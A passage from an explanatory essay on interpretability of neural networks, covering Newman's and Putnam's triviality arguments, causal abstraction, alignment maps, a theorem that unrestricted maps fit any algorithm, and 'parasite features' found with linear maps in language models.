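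This is a good reason to think that a successful network reflects some of the world's structure, but a weaker reason to think that any particular variable matches a real cause. A network could recognize cats equally well with rotated variables if its later layers rotated them back. Poldrack acknowledges that no single similarity space is the correct one for comparing patterns of activity. To show that a network has a separate variable for the angle of one filter in the light tunnel, someone would have to turn that filter alone and check that only that variable changes.

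## When any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Researchers who claim that part of a network represents part of the world have to map one onto the other, for instance with a probe or a linear fit. If such mappings are easy to find, the claim has little content. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that some mappings are too easy to find, and a theorem from 2025 raises a similar problem for neural networks.

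### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

Suppose someone says that some relation puts three objects, a, b and c, in order. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so the claim is true of any three objects, however unrelated they are, because {(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)} is such a relation. Three objects form nine ordered pairs (counting pairs such as (a, a)), so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them, and these include every arrangement that three objects can have. Someone who learns only that *some* relation has a certain structure therefore learns little more than how many objects there are.

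Naming the relation makes the claim informative. For example, the claim that three houses stand in order from west to east could be false, since two of them might be directly north and south of each other. But anyone who names the relation claims to know more than structure, which Russell's view did not allow.

Ioannis Votsis replied in *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003) that Newman had not shown structural claims to be uninformative. Set theory guarantees that three objects have relations of every kind, but a physicist can't use it to work out which structure an experiment will reveal. Sebastian Lutz distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy our theory, and Newman is right that this amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations, though not which object is which. If the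 relation is already fixed, learning that it forms a line is informative, because the same relation can't also form a loop.

Both replies rely on something besides the structure, such as an experiment, to determine which relations are meant. A mapping from a network to an algorithm needs something similar to determine which of the network's variables count.

### A rock that computes

Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A simple machine might only alternate between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second, and we can call four successive states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. Other definitions would make it go through the states of other machines. John Searle claimed on similar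 grounds that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a computation specifies how its parts affect each other and what would have happened from other states, as well as the sequence of states that occurs. On his view, a physical system implements the computation only if it has corresponding parts that affect each other in the same ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this answer precise with a theory called *causal abstraction* in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

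The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each one that computes its value from others. An intervention overrides one of these functions and holds the variable at a chosen value. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if there is a translation τ of states and a translation ω of interventions such that

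τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Run(L, i) is the set of values that the network's variables take under intervention i. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The rock fails this test because nobody has shown that putting it into state s₂ early would make it go on to A.

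### One intervention at two levels

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if both contain matching objects or both contain mismatched ones. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not succeeded.

A circuit of three XNOR gates solves the task. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares inputs A₁ and A₂ and stores the result in B₁. The second compares A₃ and A₄ and stores the result in B₂. The third compares B₁ and B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

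The neural network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two, so p is the difference between x₁ and x₂ without its sign, and q is the same for x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

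y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The first two hidden units together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when their values are equal. The next two correspond to B₂ in the same way, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, so that the first pair match and the second pair don't. An *interchange intervention* gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. Here, B₁ takes its value from an input that begins 1, 0:

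| | Circuit | First hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | y = 0.01, so C = 0 |
| B₁ from the other input | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | y = 0, so C = 1 |

The circuit and the network agree before and after the change. They also agree on the other inputs and interventions, so the circuit is an abstraction of the network.

### Alignment maps

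Someone wrote that network's weights by hand. In 2024 Atticus Geiger and other colleagues looked for the same circuit in a network that had learned the task from examples. They found no groups of units that matched the circuit's variables, but they found the variables after rotating a layer's activation space.

The rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. To intervene, researchers apply φ to the activations from two runs, called the base and the source. They copy one or more of the new coordinates from the source into the base, convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, they train φ until the outputs match what the algorithm would give.

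An alignment map can make a system look different from how it works. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes D₁, whether the first pair match, and D₂, the final answer, directly from the inputs. Its output C is a copy of D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. An alignment map can set B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair match, although no part of the circuit compares that pair separately. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair, 0 and 1, differ.

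Under this translation, the second circuit counts as carrying out the first circuit's algorithm. However, setting B₁ to 0 now requires an elaborate intervention that sets D₁ to 0 and replaces the function for D₂ with one that gives 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

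- The possible inputs can be put in a list, like all finite texts or all images of a given size.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network has at least one unit for each variable in the algorithm, in a suitable order, and a spare unit in every layer.
- The network already does the task correctly.

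The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do, and only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. A network that adds numbers could therefore be mapped to algorithms that add by carrying digits, by counting or by looking up stored answers, but not to a chess program.

The proof relies on possible activations far outnumbering inputs. Suppose φ gives each activation vector that can occur in a layer its own number and sets every new coordinate to that number. The base run might become (17, 17) and the source run (42, 42). Any one coordinate now identifies the run, so anyone with a table of runs can look up the value of any variable in the algorithm.

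An interchange intervention on the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this pair, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it represents. The pair identifies both runs, so it determines what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some activations make the network produce that output, and φ⁻¹ can send (42, 17) to them. Because there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs, there are always unused activations left for the next pair.

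In this construction, the network needs to do little more than keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The map supplies the algorithm's answer for every intervention, much as Putnam's definitions of A and B supplied the rock's computation. As with Newman's three objects, the main requirement is having enough things to arrange.

Most of the assumptions are plausible for large language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption if their activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail when a network's last layer is so narrow that some words can never be its top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice. A more important limitation is that the proof, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting, shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from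 examples.

### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether such maps can be learned. One of their tasks was *indirect object identification*, in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The right answer is "Ana".

They tested for an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. If the names follow the pattern ABBA, as in this sentence, the answer is the first name, A. If the pattern is ABAB ("Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ana gave a drink to"), the answer is the second name, B.

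Suppose the base is the first sentence and the source is a sentence about Carl and Dora with the pattern ABAB. Copying the variable from the source should change the network's answer from "Ana" to "Ben". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of test cases in which the network's top answer after the intervention matches the algorithm's.

The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task in training. Sutter and colleagues used a multi-layer neural network as a non-linear alignment map and reached 100 percent accuracy on models of every size with random, untrained weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because an untrained model can't do the task and so doesn't meet the fifth assumption.

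An untrained model has no procedure for choosing the right name. But it keeps different sentences distinct and produces a name when given suitable activations, and a flexible enough map apparently needs nothing more. The ability to choose the right name must therefore have come from training the map. A two-layer probe raises a similar concern in Othello, but it recovered little of the board from an untrained network. Here, accuracy was higher for the untrained networks than for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters.

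Training did reduce how complicated the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps of one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. Reporting only the best score would hide this difference between the trained and untrained model.

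The other main task was a version of the two-pairs problem, with a list of four numbers in place of each object. Accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which could suggest that the variables are present in earlier layers but not in the third. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. A map could also reach more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network.

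One algorithm for this task stores an exact copy of the first object, and accuracy stayed at around 50 percent with every map tried for it. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the maps were too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign that the mappings in the theorem are very contrived. That interpretation fits this algorithm but not the others, for which the maps were learnable.

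### Parasite features

Restricting φ to linear functions rules out the construction in the theorem, but a high score can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of false variable that even a linear map can find. It joins a direction that only detects some property of the input to one that only steers the output.

In English, the number of a subject determines the verb form ("the key is", "the keys are"), while its gender affects only later pronouns. A competent language model does not follow the false rule that gender determines the verb form, under which "the man next to the counter" would take "is" and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are".

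Take such a model and add one neuron, g, with no outgoing connections. Let g be −2 when the subject is a man and 2 when it is a woman. Another direction, n, controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now use a 45-degree rotation as the alignment map, with v = (g + n)/√2 and w = (n − g)/√2, and swap v between the two sentences:

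| Sentence | v | w | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −2.12 | 0.71 | −2 | −1 | is |
| Woman | 0.71 | −2.12 | 2 | −1 | is |
| Man, with v from the woman | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Woman, with v from the man | −2.12 | −2.12 | 0 | −3 | is |

Taking v from an input about a woman produces "are", and taking it from one about a man produces "is", as the false rule requires. Yet deleting the gender neuron would not change the model's output. Sutter and colleagues call v a *parasite feature* because it uses the connection from n to the verb to give gender an effect that gender does not have in the model.

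A general linear map can do this more easily than a rotation, because it has more freedom to choose where to read and where to write:

new activations = base + (s − b)w

Here s and b are the positions of the source and base along the direction that detects the property, and w is now the direction in which the map writes. The change must be large enough to flip the output when the source and base differ in the property, and small enough not to flip it when they match. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the inputs form two tight clusters along the detecting direction and are far enough from the point where the output flips. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

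The proof also seems to need the assumption that the model's ordinary outputs already follow the rule. In the example above, they do not. Passing v from one woman to another changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" although the false rule requires "are". A test that included such pairs would detect this parasite, but not one for a rule that fits the model's ordinary outputs.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

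Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation to look for parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map made a subject's gender control the verb's number, and the effect was clearly stronger than with rotations.

Their second task was adding two-digit numbers, which Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters does correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The proposed variable records whether to carry a one. For 38 + 45, the model should carry a one and answer 83. Replacing the variable's value with the one from 12 + 13, which has no carry, should change the answer to 73. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map changed the answers to those the algorithm would give.

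A high score for the gender rule does little harm, because nobody would seriously propose that rule. But many people learn to add by carrying the one, so a high score for carrying could easily persuade researchers that the model does it too. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that the variable they found is a parasite.

They moved the activations of test inputs to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal, and all the ordinary inputs were in a region where it did not change. When they repeated this for the real rule that a verb agrees in number with its subject, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

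The same method could also make the carry variable add or subtract any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy. Carrying a one should change a sum by 10, so a map that lets the carry variable change the sum by 7 probably doesn't show how the model adds.

Finally, they removed the two coordinates from the model's activations, and accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the two they had found may matter slightly more. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts. Even so, a model that relied on these coordinates to carry ones should have made many more mistakes.

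These results extend an argument about *interpretability illusions* that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues began. They described interventions that combine a disconnected direction, which distinguishes inputs but has no effect on outputs, with a dormant one, which affects outputs but does not normally vary with the input. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a disconnected direction need not make an intervention misleading, because a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers do not use. This reply only partly applies to the new argument, because neither direction in a parasite feature has to be disconnected or dormant. The model may use gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs, and the mistake is to treat the two as a single variable.

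### Restricting the maps

The most common remedy is to allow only simple alignment maps, but every restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Matching variables to groups of neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Using rotations or other linear maps assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that information lies along directions or in flat subspaces of activation space. Unrestricted maps require neither assumption, but the theorem shows that they can map any network to any algorithm.

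Researchers disagree about how often the linear hypothesis fails. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues reply in effect that these are not clear exceptions, since a linear map can pick out the plane that contains a circle. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although Róbert Csordás, Geiger and two colleagues had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks.

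Using linear maps to settle the disagreement would be circular, because they would miss a variable encoded in any other form. Neuroscientists have an outside standard, since they can test what kind of map predicts the activity of one monkey's neurons from another's. Researchers who study a single language model have no obvious equivalent. They can at least report how accuracy grows with the complexity of the map, for both the trained model and an untrained one. In the experiments with names, this growth distinguished the trained model from the untrained one much better than the highest accuracy did.

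Another approach is to fix the map before looking at the network, as Artur d'Avila Garcez and Simon Odense do for logic with *semantic encodings*. Roughly, a network encodes a set of logical statements if the fixed rule maps the states in which the network settles to exactly the assignments of true and false that make the statements true.

Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b. Neuron a keeps its value, and b switches on if either neuron is on. The network can settle only in the states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If 1 means "true", these are the three cases in which "if A, then B" holds, so the network encodes that statement. If 1 means "true" for a but "false" for b, the same states encode "A and B are not both true". If any translation is allowed, the three states could stand for any three of the four combinations of truth values, including the three that make "A or B" true. Newman's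 problem therefore returns unless something fixes the translation.

When someone designs a network to store logical rules, the designer chooses how to translate between the network's states and those rules. This assumes that the network stores its knowledge in the states it settles into, encoded as the designer intended. Nobody chose a translation for a language model trained on text, so although a semantic encoding can define exactly what it would mean for the model to contain a rule, someone still has to find the translation and defend it.

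### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues would rather not restrict the maps in the definition of implementation, because even an unrestricted map can be used to control the network. Every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the predicted effect. They are therefore inclined to accept that even the circuit with the idle variable D₁ implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases nobody has yet examined.

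Suppose a child succeeds on pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed on pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, either we had the wrong algorithm or it applies only to shapes and faces.

The alignment maps for the name task failed a test of this kind. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on some names and tested them on others, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not where the model records their order. Some evidence does support the approach, however. Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different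 currency.

This remedy assumes that a network stores a variable in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the network used one direction for the order of common names and another for rare ones, a map trained on common names would fail on rare ones, even though it matched a direction the network really uses.

However, testing a map on new cases does not expose every parasite. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama reviews such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant". They trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map still worked because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and has a direction that steers sentiment.

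The topic rule fails on ordinary sentences, where a model classifies a sentence about an excellent dinner by the adjective. The carry rule gives the right answer to every sum, so predicting new sums can't show whether the model carries ones. Researchers would need a case in which carrying and some other method lead to different results, such as a characteristic pattern of errors.

The demand for prediction also affects whether a network can misrepresent anything. Suppose a network follows the two-pairs circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. We want to say that it represents sameness and gets this pair wrong. But an algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no error. If perfect fit were the only standard, every error would become part of the algorithm in this way. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring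 the simpler algorithm, without the exception, when it predicts more or when the larger system treats the network's answer for that pair as a mistake.

### Checking that the parts belong together

The tests on the addition model suggest a third remedy, checking whether the direction that detects a property and the direction that steers the output form one variable. Sutter and colleagues count two directions as independent if they concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one does not affect the decision made along the other. They consider either condition sufficient in general, but neither necessary.

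This remedy assumes that a network keeps a variable and its effect close together in the layer under study. In a genuine case, inputs that differ in the property should already lie in different output regions, as singular and plural subjects did. Removing the variable should also damage performance, assuming the network doesn't store a second copy elsewhere. A network might break the first assumption even when the map is genuine. It could record a carry along one direction in layer 20 and only in a later layer transfer it to the direction that controls the tens digit. The inputs in layer 20 would then look unrelated to the output regions, even though a later layer uses them.

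Removing the variable helps to distinguish this case from a parasite, because a network that relied on the recorded carry would add badly without it. Llama added almost as well as before, which is good evidence that it doesn't use the two coordinates that the map found. It may still carry ones in some other form, perhaps one that no linear map can read.
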